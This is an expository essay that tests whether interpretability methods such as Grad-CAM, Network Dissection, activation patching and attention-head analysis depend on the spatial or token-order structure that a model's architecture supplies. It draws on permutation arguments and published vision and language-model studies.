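# Does interpretability depend on structure supplied by a model's architecture?

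## What an architecture fixes in advance, and the argument to be tested

Interpretability is the attempt to explain what happens inside a neural network. A network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps, and training sets the numbers (the weights) that govern those steps. Anyone with a copy of the network can look up every weight, but what the weights do is mostly unexplained. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that tries to explain it. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the branch's aim as reverse engineering, or taking a network apart into components and causal mechanisms that people can understand.

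Designers choose a model's architecture by hand. Before training starts, they decide which units connect to which and which weights must be equal to each other. These choices carry assumptions about the data, for example that neighbouring pixels belong together or that words come in an order. Such an assumption is called an architectural prior, or inductive bias. Interpretability researchers rely on the same assumptions, often without saying so. A heat map laid over a photograph makes sense only because the network's internal units still correspond to locations in the photograph. This raises the worry that interpretability tools may stop working if more general models do without such assumptions.

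### Positions and channels

A network's activations are the numbers it computes on the way from input to output. In most current models, the activations at each layer form an array with one vector for each position in the input. The array's position axis runs across these vectors, and its channel axis runs across the numbers inside each vector.

*Neural World Models for Computer Vision* (2023) describes how a vision transformer cuts an image of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, giving a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. The smallest model in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) represents each patch as a vector of 768 numbers. One layer's activations for one image are therefore an array of 196 rows and 768 columns, about 150,000 numbers. Row 1 belongs to the top left patch, and row 15 belongs to the patch directly beneath it. The columns,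 or channels, have no such spatial order, so nothing in the image puts channel 300 beside channel 301.

A sentence of ten tokens (words or pieces of words) gives a smaller array of the same type, with 10 rows and, in a model of similar width, 768 columns. Row 4 belongs to the fourth token. The input again orders the rows but not the columns. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) draws an image network's array as a cube, with two axes for position in the image and the third for the channel. Flattening the two spatial axes into one list gives the array above.

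Convolutional networks build the most structure into the position axis. In a fully connected network, every unit computes a weighted sum over all the units of the previous layer, and *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* (2019) presents the convolutional network as a special case with two restrictions. Locality limits each sum to a small box of adjacent units. Weight sharing makes every position use the same weights, so each channel amounts to one detector run across the image. Designers had good reasons for both restrictions that are unrelated to interpretability. Mori and Weber (2026), in *The role of locality and weight sharing in convolutional neural networks*, studied a mathematical model in which one network learns to imitate a convolutional one. When the positions were uncorrelated, weight sharing sped up learning by a factor exactly equal to the number of positions.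 Locality helped separately. With D numbers at each position, a filter of the right width needed on the order of D examples, while one that was too wide needed on the order of D log D. Correlations between positions, which are common in natural images, could shrink the advantage of weight sharing.

A vision transformer keeps a row for each patch but discards most of the image's geometry. Its layers use attention to move information between positions. For each position, a layer computes a score against every position, turns the scores into weights that sum to one, and uses them to take a weighted sum of the positions' vectors. This operation does not favour near patches over far ones. Dosovitskiy and colleagues add a learned vector, called a position embedding, to each patch to mark its position. At the start of training, these embeddings hold no information about where the patches sit in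 two dimensions, so the network has to learn from data that the patch in row 15 lies beneath the patch in row 1. They report building in the image's two-dimensional structure by hand at only two points, when they cut the image into patches and when they interpolate the position embeddings to fit an image of a different resolution.

In a transformer language model, the rows are tokens in reading order. A mask stops each token from attending to later ones. Older models add a position embedding to each token at the input, while Zhang and colleagues report that modern ones typically apply position inside the attention step. The array runs through the model as the residual stream, and each layer takes it as input and adds its result back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) showed in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that attention's operations separate along the array's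 two axes. The attention weights multiply the array on its position side and blend tokens, while learned matrices multiply it on its channel side and transform each token's vector separately. The feed-forward block, which follows attention in each layer, also treats each row separately. Row 4 therefore remains the fourth token's row from the first layer to the last, although by the later layers it may hold a lot of information about other tokens.

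### Four basic tools and terms

A feature is a direction or pattern in the activations that stands for something in the input or the task, such as a floppy ear in a photograph or the mood of a sentence. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers don't generally agree on a stricter definition.

A probe is a small model, often a linear classifier, that researchers train to predict a known property of the input from a network's activations. High accuracy shows that the activations contain this information, but not that the network uses it.

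A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers adopted it because networks seem to store more features than they have units, so a single unit often responds to several unrelated things.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from one run of a model into another to see what changes. In an illustration by Ferrando and colleagues, a model completing "Rome is in" switches its answer from "Italy" to "France" when it receives an activation from a run on "Paris is in".

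### The argument in three premises

The pessimistic view has circulated for some years, mostly in loose form. The forum post *DL towards the unaligned Recursive Self-Optimization attractor* predicts that learning machines will reconfigure their own internal architecture, and that interpretability will fail along with every constraint human designers place on that architecture. A milder version, in *how transparency changed over time*, is that features experts build by hand make a model easier to interpret, but general methods that use more computation tend to displace them. In one of its examples of such features, three drawn from climate science were enough for a simple model to detect clouds in arctic satellite images.

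Stated carefully, the argument has three premises:

1. **Dependence.** Present methods work because the architecture supplies structure.
2. **Loss.** More general future models will have less of that structure.
3. **No recovery.** Structure that is not built in cannot be recovered at acceptable cost.

The conclusion is that present methods will work much less well on more general future models.

The conclusion follows only if all three premises hold. If the dependence premise is false, and a probe works as well on a shuffled array as on an ordered one, then future models can lose the order without making the probe less effective. If the methods do depend on the order but the loss premise is false, future models will still have the order, and the dependence is harmless. If both of those premises hold but recovering the order takes little extra work, researchers can restore it and keep using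 their existing tools.

The argument is valid only if "that structure" means the same thing in every premise. Showing that heat maps depend on the image grid and that future language models will reason outside the token sequence would not prove the conclusion, because these are different structures that serve different tools. The premises can also be true to different degrees. A method may depend heavily on token order and not at all on the order of channels, so the argument can succeed for one axis and fail for the other.

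Results from vision give the loss premise some surface plausibility. When Dosovitskiy and colleagues trained a transformer on about a million images, it scored a few percentage points below comparable convolutional networks. With 14 million to 300 million images, it matched or beat them. They summarized the result as "large scale training trumps inductive bias". This is evidence that one prior became dispensable in one domain, but it falls far short of establishing a general law.

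Two other positions are easy to confuse with this argument. *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* argues nearly the opposite, that matrix operations are by far the easiest to understand of all the known ways to build general intelligence, and that the difficulty of interpreting them comes from the domain they train on and has little to do with their structure. If that is right, the dependence premise overstates how much architecture contributes to what researchers can read now. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes the sceptical view that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, so the best models are bound to be uninterpretable. That objection would apply even to a model with a perfect grid at every layer, and refuting any of the three premises would not answer it.

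### Scrambling a trained network

A thought experiment helps to test the premises one at a time. We reorder a trained network's positions by a fixed permutation, adjusting the weights where necessary so that its behaviour stays the same. This is a relabelling, since every unit keeps its signal and only the order changes. We then ask which tools still work for a researcher who does not know the permutation.

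For a transformer the relabelling costs almost nothing. Xu, Xiang and colleagues (2023), in *Permutation Equivariance of Transformers and Its Applications*, proved that a transformer encoder satisfies

Enc(PZ) = P Enc(Z)

where Z is the array with one row per token and P is any reordering of the rows. Shuffle the rows going in, and the same vectors come out in the shuffled order, with no weight changed. Each patch or token takes its position embedding along, since the model adds the embedding before the shuffle. In a language model one must also shuffle the mask, so that every token still has access to exactly its old predecessors.

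Convolution is the exception in that proof, because a sliding window assumes that neighbours are adjacent in the array. There is a way round this. As *Finding the Needle in the Haystack with Convolutions* explains, every convolutional network has a fully connected twin that computes the same function, with weight matrices that are mostly zeros and repeat the same few numbers. Reordering the rows and columns of those matrices then does the job. Guessing the key is hopeless in either case: 196 patches have more than 10^365 possible orders. (Ten tokens have about 3.6 million.)

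Relabelling the channels takes nothing from the researcher that the input had supplied, since they had no order to begin with. The harsher treatment for them is mixing, where each new channel carries a blend of all the old ones. Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, proved that a transformer can absorb any such blend that preserves lengths, that is, any multiplication by an orthogonal matrix Q, for which QQᵀ is the identity. The recipe is to replace the array X by XQ throughout:

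- Multiply the embedding matrix, and every matrix that writes to the residual stream, by Q on the right.
- Multiply every matrix that takes input from the residual stream, and the final output matrix, by Qᵀ on the left.

A layer that used to compute XW now computes (XQ)(QᵀW), which equals XW, so its nonlinear step receives the same numbers as before. The normalisation between layers still works if it only divides each vector by its length, because Q preserves length. The older LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out one direction in the space, as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This subtraction has to be folded into the neighbouring matrices first. *GLF-Q* (2026) applies the construction to vision transformers, rotating the patch and position embeddings by the same matrix.

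In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) multiplied the matrices of a language model by a random rotation and measured its prediction error again. The model had 200 million parameters and 1,280 channels. Its error was about 3.02 before the rotation, and the rotation changed it by much less than the difference between two training runs with different random seeds.

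Inside the feed-forward block, a nonlinear function acts on each number separately, so mixing the numbers there would change the output. Such places have a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture singles out particular directions, and single neurons there are more likely to carry meaning. Similarly, adjusting a transformer's shared weights cannot, in general, compensate for mixing its positions, because the feed-forward block processes each position separately. When raw pixels enter a fully connected layer, however, the first weight matrix can undo any invertible mixing of them.

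A linear probe, for example, scores an activation vector x by its dot product with a learned direction w. Mixing rotates x, but rotating w in the same way keeps every score the same, so a probe retrained on the mixed activations can reach exactly the old accuracy. A researcher who reads only channel 300 loses information, because what that channel used to carry is now spread over all 768 channels.

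### Harder to read and harder to analyse

Suppose a method scores each of the 196 patches by how much it contributed to the label "dog". On the original network, the scores form a bright blob over the dog. On the relabelled network, the same 196 scores look like speckle. A person learns very little from the speckle, but the same patch still has the largest score, and deleting it would still have the same effect on the output. Applying the right permutation would make the scores legible again. Much of that permutation may be recoverable from the data, since readings from neighbouring sensors tend to correlate.

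Now suppose the method first averages each score with those of its neighbours to suppress noise. On the relabelled network, it averages scores from unrelated parts of the image, so its answer is wrong whether a person or a program reads it. Here the method itself uses the layout. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes a similar distinction by listing faithfulness and human legibility as separate things that an evaluation of an explanation has to balance.

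The dependence premise is much easier to defend if it means only that people need the layout to read results. But then it supports a weaker conclusion, that researchers will need better displays or a program that sorts the patches. The alarming conclusion follows only if the methods themselves need the layout and the layout is hard to recover.

The thought experiment is a limited test of the no-recovery premise. Scrambling hides an order that a trained network already has, so some permutation always restores it. A model trained without a grid might organise itself quite differently, and then no permutation would turn its activations into a picture. Success on a scrambled network is therefore good evidence that hidden structure can be recovered, but weaker evidence about structure that never formed.

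## What image interpretability takes from spatial layout

Image models are a natural place to test whether interpretability depends on architecture, because researchers designed several of the best-known interpretability tools around the spatial structure of convolutional networks. Grad-CAM, Network Dissection and feature visualization all use the layout of the image, but at different steps, so scrambling that layout harms them in different ways.

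### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that raised a network's score for one class, such as "dog". The method that Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Grad-CAM* has five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the activations of the last convolutional layer. In VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, each channel of this layer is a grid of 14 by 14 cells. Write A^k_ij for the activation of channel k in row i and column j.
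2. For each activation, compute the gradient of the class score y^c, which is the rate at which the score would change if that activation rose slightly.
3. Average the gradients over all Z = 196 cells, which gives one weight per channel: α^c_k = (1/Z) Σ_i Σ_j ∂y^c/∂A^k_ij.
4. In each cell, add up the channels using these weights, and replace negative totals with zero: L^c_ij = max(0, Σ_k α^c_k A^k_ij).
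5. Enlarge the 14 by 14 map to the size of the image by interpolation and lay it over the photograph.

In a toy layer with four cells and two channels, the first channel has activations 3, 1, 0, 0 and weight 0.5, and the second has activations 0, 0, 2, 2 and weight −0.25. The weighted totals are 1.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5, and setting the negative totals to zero gives the map 1.5, 0.5, 0, 0. If we swap the first and last cells, the map becomes 0, 0.5, 0, 1.5, the same numbers in a new order.

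The calculation therefore does not use the layout until step 5. The average in step 3 does not depend on the order of the values, and step 4 treats each cell separately. In step 5, the interpolation blends adjacent cells, and the overlay puts cell (i, j) on region (i, j) of the photograph.

The overlay makes sense only if cell (i, j) still describes region (i, j) after thirteen convolutional layers. Selvaraju and colleagues expect this because convolutional features retain spatial information, whereas fully connected layers lose it. The architecture only partly guarantees this correspondence. Each convolution has a small window, but the region that can affect a cell grows from layer to layer. By the last convolutional layer of VGG-16, a cell can respond to a square 196 pixels wide in an image 224 pixels wide. A bright cell shows that something in that square raised the score, so drawing it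 at the square's centre is an approximation.

The approximation is still useful. Selvaraju and colleagues drew a box around the largest connected bright area and compared it with the object's true location. They got the class or the box wrong for 56.5% of images, against 61.1% for an older method that uses gradients at the pixels. Both figures include the 30.4% of images that the network misclassified. Finding a connected area also requires the layout, so this test would fail on a scrambled map even if its values were correct.

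### Network Dissection and feature visualization

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) introduced Network Dissection, a method for checking whether single channels detect concepts that people can name. They assembled images in which every pixel carries labels for what it shows, such as a lamp, a leg or a colour. They enlarged each channel's activation map to the size of the image and kept the locations where the activation was in the channel's top 0.5%. To compare this region with the pixels labelled as lamp, for example, they divided the area where the two overlap by the total area they cover. If this ratio exceeded 0.04 over the whole dataset, they counted the channel as a lamp detector.

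Relabelling damages this method more than it damages Grad-CAM, because this method uses the layout to calculate its scores. Once the cells are out of order, a lamp detector's active region no longer overlaps the lamp, and its score drops sharply.

The method also depends on the channel axis. Bau and colleagues used a random rotation to mix the 256 channels of one layer of AlexNet, an early convolutional network. The number of distinct concepts that had a detector fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information.

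Feature visualization starts from an image of random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to raise the activation of a chosen unit or channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) reports that this procedure alone produces nonsensical high-frequency patterns, so researchers add constraints. They may penalise differences between neighbouring pixels, or shift and rotate the image slightly between steps. They may also adjust the image's spatial frequencies instead of its pixels, which helps because a pixel's correlation with its left neighbour is much the same across the image. All of these constraints require knowing which pixels are neighbours.

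However, these methods need spatial layout only at the input. The position of a hidden unit doesn't matter, so a researcher could rearrange the units within every internal layer and still get the same picture. The same is true of heat maps that show the gradient at each pixel, and of methods that cover parts of the image and measure how the output changes. All of these tools use the spatial layout of the photograph, which the researcher has whatever the model's architecture is. The claim that interpretability depends on structure supplied by the architecture is therefore false for a large group of image methods, if it refers to structure inside the network.

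### Reading the grid off the wiring

Even when a method needs the internal layout, relabelling a convolutional network does not hide it well. Suppose a researcher receives a fully connected layer equivalent to a convolutional one, with its inputs and outputs in scrambled order. The researcher can still tell from the nonzero weights which inputs each unit uses.

With 3 by 3 filters, a unit away from the border uses nine inputs. It shares six of them with each unit directly beside, above or below it, four with each diagonal neighbour, and three or fewer with any unit further away. A researcher can rebuild the interior of the grid from the weights alone by linking each pair of units that share six inputs, though the result may be rotated or mirrored. So the no-recovery premise fails for Network Dissection on convolutional networks, although the dependence premise holds.

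This shortcut doesn't work on a vision transformer, because its attention layers connect every patch to every other patch. To unscramble one, a researcher would have to use its position embeddings or the statistics of its activations.

### Explanations that come from the architecture

Architecture can also add details to an explanation that don't reflect what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (saliency map is another name for this kind of heat map). They replaced the weights of trained classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps at each stage. A map that explains what the network learned should change when the learned weights are randomized.

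Maps from plain gradients and from Grad-CAM changed as the researchers randomized the network's layers. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values as it carries the gradient back through the network, produced almost the same map throughout. Integrated Gradients averages gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the average by the input. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after the researchers randomized several blocks of layers, but the signs of the scores stopped matching the original almost immediately.

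Adebayo and colleagues then showed how convolution can produce such outlines, using a network small enough to analyse by hand. It slides one 3 by 3 filter w over a grey image, sets negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ_k Σ_l a_(i+k, j+l) w_kl

where k and l each run from −1 to 1, and a is 1 where the filter's result was positive and 0 elsewhere. In a uniform region all the values of a are equal, so every pixel gets the same gradient. Near an edge they differ, so the edge shows up in the map. None of this requires training. A convincing outline of an object can come from the photograph and the sliding filter alone.

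Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023) agreed that heat maps should depend on the weights, but argued in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the test is a poor way to rank methods. One of its similarity measures, SSIM, gives the best scores to maps of uncorrelated noise, so a noisy method passes more easily than a clean one. Randomizing from the top also leaves the lower layers intact for much of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them cannot either, so a faithful map should leave the lake dark before and after the upper layers are randomized. Binder and colleagues also blurred the regions that each map rated highest and tracked how fast the class score fell. On this measure, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

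Later papers have taken the criticism into account. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the randomization test only as a complementary check, and *Playing the network backward* (2026) keeps the test but drops SSIM. The criticism makes the test's results for particular methods less reliable, but it doesn't affect the one-filter derivation. Intact lower layers also cannot explain why Guided Backpropagation's maps survived even after Adebayo and colleagues randomized the whole network.

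*Deep Image Prior*, by Ulyanov, Vedaldi and Lempitsky (2017), measures more directly what convolution contributes. They fitted a convolutional network, starting from random weights, to a single image with no other training data. The network fitted a natural photograph much faster than the same photograph with its pixels shuffled. Because the two targets differ only in pixel order, this is a relabelling test of the architecture itself. When they fitted the network to noisy photographs and stopped early, it removed much of the noise. Its best score was 31.00 decibels, close to the 31.42 of a well-known algorithm designed for the task.

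Ulyanov and colleagues also used the untrained network for an interpretability task, reconstructing images from AlexNet's internal activations. The results looked far more natural than those from an earlier method that only penalised differences between neighbouring pixels. AlexNet was the same in both cases, so some of the naturalness must come from the untrained network.

These results complicate the pessimistic argument. Image explanations look clear partly because of convolution, regardless of what the model has learned. A model without convolution would produce less attractive pictures, but some of the lost clarity would have been misleading.

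### Patch vectors that stop describing their patch

A vision transformer keeps one vector for each image patch, but its architecture doesn't force that vector to keep describing the patch. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet, Oquab and colleagues found vectors that had largely stopped doing so. They studied the largest version of DINOv2, a vision model trained on unlabelled images. About 2% of its patch vectors were roughly ten times as long as the others. These outliers mostly sat in plain background areas, where a patch closely resembles its neighbours, and they appeared as bright specks in the model's attention maps.

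Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on ordinary and outlier vectors. The probes correctly predicted a patch's position 41.7% of the time from an ordinary vector, but only 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers gave better predictions about the whole image. On a dataset of aircraft types, probes were right 79.1% of the time using one outlier, compared with 17.1% using one ordinary vector. The researchers interpret these results to mean that large models reuse redundant patches to store global information.

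To fix this, they added a few extra rows, which they call registers, that belong to no patch. In models with registers, the outliers disappeared from the patch rows. An object-finding algorithm that relies on smooth maps improved from 35.3% to 55.4% on a standard dataset with DINOv2, but fell slightly from 38.8% to 37.1% with another model, OpenCLIP.

Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026) reproduced most of this in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, but also found outliers in small models. The outliers behaved differently in transformers with more built-in spatial structure. In Swin, for example, which restricts attention to local windows, outliers were slightly better than ordinary vectors for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch. Removing outliers may not require retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) does it by editing the activations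 of the neurons that create them. Registers also carry useful information. When Drexlin, Hense and Dippel (2026) used them alongside the patches to generate images in *Decoding Register Tokens Preserves Global Scene Details*, a standard error measure fell by 9.8%.

Registers solved only part of the problem. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a successor with 6.7 billion parameters that had registers from the start, yet its patch vectors still became less local during training. The model kept getting better at classifying whole images, but its accuracy at segmentation (labelling each part of an image) began to fall after about 200,000 training steps and eventually dropped below its early level.

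The DINOv3 team's solution, Gram anchoring, changes the training objective. Let X_S be the array of the model's patch vectors, each scaled to length one, and let X_G be the same array from an earlier version of the model. Training then penalises

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖²

Each entry of X_S X_Sᵀ is the similarity between two patches, so the penalty preserves which patches resemble each other while letting the vectors change. Multiplying X_S by an orthogonal matrix Q doesn't affect the penalty, because X_S Q Qᵀ X_Sᵀ equals X_S X_Sᵀ. In the best configuration, the penalty raised a segmentation score from 50.3 to 55.7. The benefits may vary. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) tested a variant that took its reference similarities from the original DINO model. It substantially improved the matching of points between two views of a scene in a medium-sized transformer,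 but not consistently in a larger one.

In all of these models, the position axis was intact and correctly labelled. But heat maps also rely on each row representing its own patch, and whether the rows still did so depended heavily on training.

### Does locality help people understand features?

The most direct evidence comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx et al., 2026), which measured how well people understand the features of six vision transformers. Two of them, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled images. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, which developers adapt to many tasks, and are the same size as ViT-B.

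The researchers extracted features from each model's patch vectors with a sparse autoencoder. For each of 559 images, they picked the three features that mattered most to the model's classification, which gave 1,677 trials per model. To learn what a feature was, participants saw a synthetic image and nine photographs that strongly activate it, along with heat maps of where it responds in the photographs. The heat maps came from RISE, a method that covers random parts of an image and records how the response changes.

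Participants then did one of two tasks. In one, they clicked on the place in a new photograph where they expected the feature to respond. The localizability score compares the click with that photograph's heat map, with 50 as chance and 100 as the hottest point. In the other, they described the feature in words. A vision-language model rated how well each description fitted the photographs (plausibility, for which chance is about 0.19), and a language model rated how similar different people's descriptions were (agreement). The researchers collected more than 15,000 responses and analysed about 13,400, from the 377 participants who passed their quality checks. The median scores were:

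| Model | Trained on | Localizability | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | labelled images | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | labelled images | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | images alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | images alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | images and text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | images and text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

Every foundation model scored below ViT-B on all three measures. People felt most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest localizability and agreement. How well a model classified images, segmented them or grouped the parts of an object did not significantly predict any of the scores. Model size may not reliably predict interpretability either, as *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found for heat maps.

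Locality did predict the scores. Colin and colleagues measured it on each feature's heat maps with the formula

H = (√n − ‖x‖₁/‖x‖₂) / (√n − 1)

where n is the number of pixels, ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the heat values, and ‖x‖₂ is the square root of the sum of their squares. H is 0 if the heat is uniform and 1 if it is all on one pixel. On a four-pixel image with equal heat on two pixels, it is about 0.59. Across the six models, average locality correlated at 0.91 with localizability, 0.99 with plausibility and 0.82 with agreement. The other good predictor, with correlations of about 0.85, was whether a model's broad similarity judgments matched people's, for example on whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass.

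These strong correlations are based on only six models. A standard 95% confidence interval around 0.91 would run from roughly 0.4 to 0.99. The paper labels the figures as rank correlations, but they are probably ordinary linear correlations, because the highest rank correlations that six models without ties can produce are 0.89, 0.94 and 1. Colin and colleagues acknowledge that with so few models they cannot separate locality from other properties that may vary with it.

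The click evidence is also somewhat circular. Having people point at a place is likely to favour features that respond in one place, and the click scores and the locality measure both come from RISE heat maps. When the researchers rescored the clicks with a different heat-map method, ViT-B still ranked first, but the new ranking correlated with the old one at only 0.71, which was not statistically significant. The plausibility result is better evidence because participants in that task answered in words instead of choosing a location. But they saw the RISE maps too, so diffuse features may simply have been harder to display.

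The relabelling test exposes a further problem with H, which stays the same when a heat map's pixels are shuffled. H depends only on the pixels' values, so it measures how few pixels carry the heat, not whether they are neighbours. Colin and colleagues also tried a measure that does respond to grouping, based on how well the heat map compresses as an image file. The results pointed in the same direction, but only the measure's correlation with agreement was significant. The study is therefore stronger evidence for the value of concentrated responses than for that of spatial neighbourhoods.

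Colin and colleagues use DINOv3 to argue that the foundation models' lower scores are not "architectural destiny". It is a transformer of the same size as DINOv2, yet it scored almost nine points higher on localizability, which they link to a training objective that promotes local features. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of that objective, because DINOv3 also differs from DINOv2 in its training data, patch size and position embeddings. CLIP scored the same as DINOv3 without such an objective. *DINOv3* also reports that the smaller versions learned by imitating the 6.7-billion-parameter model, without Gram anchoring of their own, so any benefit from anchoring reached them indirectly.

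The broader claim that a patch grid is not enough to make features understandable does not depend on DINOv3. ViT-B and SigLIP have nearly the same architecture and the same patch size, but their localizability scores differ by almost 15 points, most plausibly because they were trained differently. This study cannot show whether a patch grid is necessary, because all six models have one.

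## What language-model interpretability takes from token position

A language model keeps one row of activations for each token, in reading order. Some interpretability tools compare a row with the row at the same position in another run of the model. Others treat the rows as separate vectors and would work equally well with them in any order. So only some of these tools depend on the positional structure that the architecture supplies.

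### Patching a factual prompt

Activation patching relies heavily on position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an experiment that patches one activation from a run on "The Louvre is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in" and measures how far the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris". Repeating this at every layer and position shows where the model holds the fact that differs between the prompts.

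Take a model with 12 layers and the prompt "The Colosseum is in the city of". Llama-3.1-70B needs four tokens for "Colosseum", as Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) note in *PatchLens*. If every other word takes one token, the prompt has ten. The other prompt is about a landmark in Paris, and its name must also take four tokens. That gives 120 sites, one for each layer and position, and 120 patched runs. An idealised result might look like this:

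| Layers | Where a patch changes "Rome" to "Paris" | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | nowhere | the name is still spread over four tokens |
| 3–7 | position 5, the last piece of the name | the model has gathered the name there |
| 8–12 | position 10, "of" | the fact has moved to the token that predicts the next word |

Ten of the 120 patches change the answer, and they trace the fact's route through the model.

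The researcher loses this result by treating each layer as a single site and replacing all ten of its vectors at once. Everything above that layer depends only on those vectors, so the rest of the run is identical to the run on the Paris prompt. All 12 patches give "Paris", even at layers 1 and 2, so the researcher can't tell from them where the model holds the fact.

Averaging the ten vectors into one is no better. If the runs differ only in row 5, by a vector d, their averages differ by d/10. Adding d/10 to every row makes a tenth of the required change to row 5 and also changes nine rows that should stay the same. The average also discards word order. At the input, "Is Rome north of Naples" and "Is Naples north of Rome" have the same average, because they contain the same tokens and fill the same positions.

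Relabelling does not cause this problem. If someone shuffles the rows of both runs in the same way, row 5 of one run still corresponds to row 5 of the other, and the 120 results are the same numbers in a new order. Patching depends on matching rows between the runs, but not on which rows are neighbours.

Real models show a similar route. In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) gave Gemma-3-4B-it, which has 34 layers, five examples of countries and their capitals, followed by "Q: Russia" and, on a new line, "A:". They then replaced the vector at "Russia" with the one at "Japan" from a matching prompt. Up to layer 21 this changed the answer from Moscow to Tokyo, but from layer 22 on it had no effect, because the later tokens (a line break, the letter A and a colon) already carried the answer. Information about a phrase can also collect at its last word. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues,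 the vector at "Tower" in "Eiffel Tower" is closest to the word "France" at layer 20, with "Paris" third. Copying it into a prompt about the Colosseum changes the answer from Rome to Paris.

A row's token is therefore a poor guide to what the row holds in later layers, and a reader who assumes that the colon's row is about the colon will be misled. This doesn't invalidate patching, which compares the colon's row in one run with the same row in another.

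The result of patching also depends on the direction of the copy. Heimersheim and Nanda use "denoising" for copying an activation from a run with the right answer into a run on a corrupted prompt, which tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. "Noising" copies the other way and tests whether the activation is necessary. In their toy circuit for completing "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention operation copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron responds to the combination. Restoring one of the two words does not bring back "Prize", but corrupting either one removes it. The first two layers in the table above are similar, since one correct piece of a four-token name may not identify the landmark, but one wrong piece may be enough to stop the model from identifying it. A blank area on a patching map can thus mean that the information is spread over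 several positions.

### Attention patterns and induction heads

Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which perform attention in parallel with different weights. A head's attention pattern lists how much each token takes from every earlier token. Researchers often draw this pattern as arrows between words.

The best-known circuit found in such patterns continues repeated text. In the sequence ABCAB, the model should predict C after the second B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains that this takes two kinds of head. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each token into the row of the token after it, so C's row records that B came before it. In a later layer, an induction head at the second B uses that record to attend to C and raises C's score. These two kinds of head are enough in a small attention-only model, but the mechanism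 is more complex in larger models.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) tracked how the circuit formed in a model trained on a simplified version of the task. By training step 200, heads in the first layer attended to the preceding token, and heads in the second attended to the token after the match. No head did either at step 120. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) looked for the same behaviour in a language model by scoring 192 heads on 50 short passages. One score was the share of attention on the preceding token, and another was the share on tokens following an earlier match. All five induction heads were in layer 12.

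These scores depend on token order. If someone relabels the positions, a previous-token head's attention seems to jump at random and its score collapses. The induction score also depends on token identity, because a researcher has to know which tokens repeat.

However, the mask in a language model makes the order easy to recover. Attention gives a positive weight to every token that the mask allows. The first token can attend only to itself, so its row of the attention pattern has one nonzero weight. The second token's row has two, and the tenth's has ten. Counting the nonzero weights in each row therefore recovers the reading order from a single run. So the dependence premise holds for these scores, but the no-recovery premise fails. This method doesn't work on models without a mask, and it only partly works on layers that restrict attention to a short window.

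Attention weights can mislead even when the token order is intact. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) reports that heads that attend mainly to the first token are widespread in language models with 100 million parameters or more, though absent from the first two layers. Researchers call the first token an attention sink because it attracts attention regardless of its content. To account for such cases, Zahedi and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to, so a token that receives a lot of attention but supplies a very short vector counts for little.

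### Tools that take one row at a time

The logit lens shows which token an intermediate vector is closest to. A language model's output matrix turns the last layer's vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens applies the model's final normalisation and the same matrix to a vector from an earlier layer, as if the model had stopped there. It uses no vectors from other positions, so shuffling the positions doesn't change the tokens it produces.

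The logit lens needs earlier layers to use the same directions as the output. Rotating the whole model consistently, as in the scrambling experiment, doesn't affect the lens if the researcher also has the rotated output matrix. Layers tend to share directions because they all add to the same residual stream, but this doesn't guarantee that they will. According to *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026), the middle layers often look like noise through the logit lens. The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a map from each layer's vectors to the output's directions. For the prompt "It was the best of times, it was the", it shows the computation of "worst" starting six layers earlier than the logit lens does.

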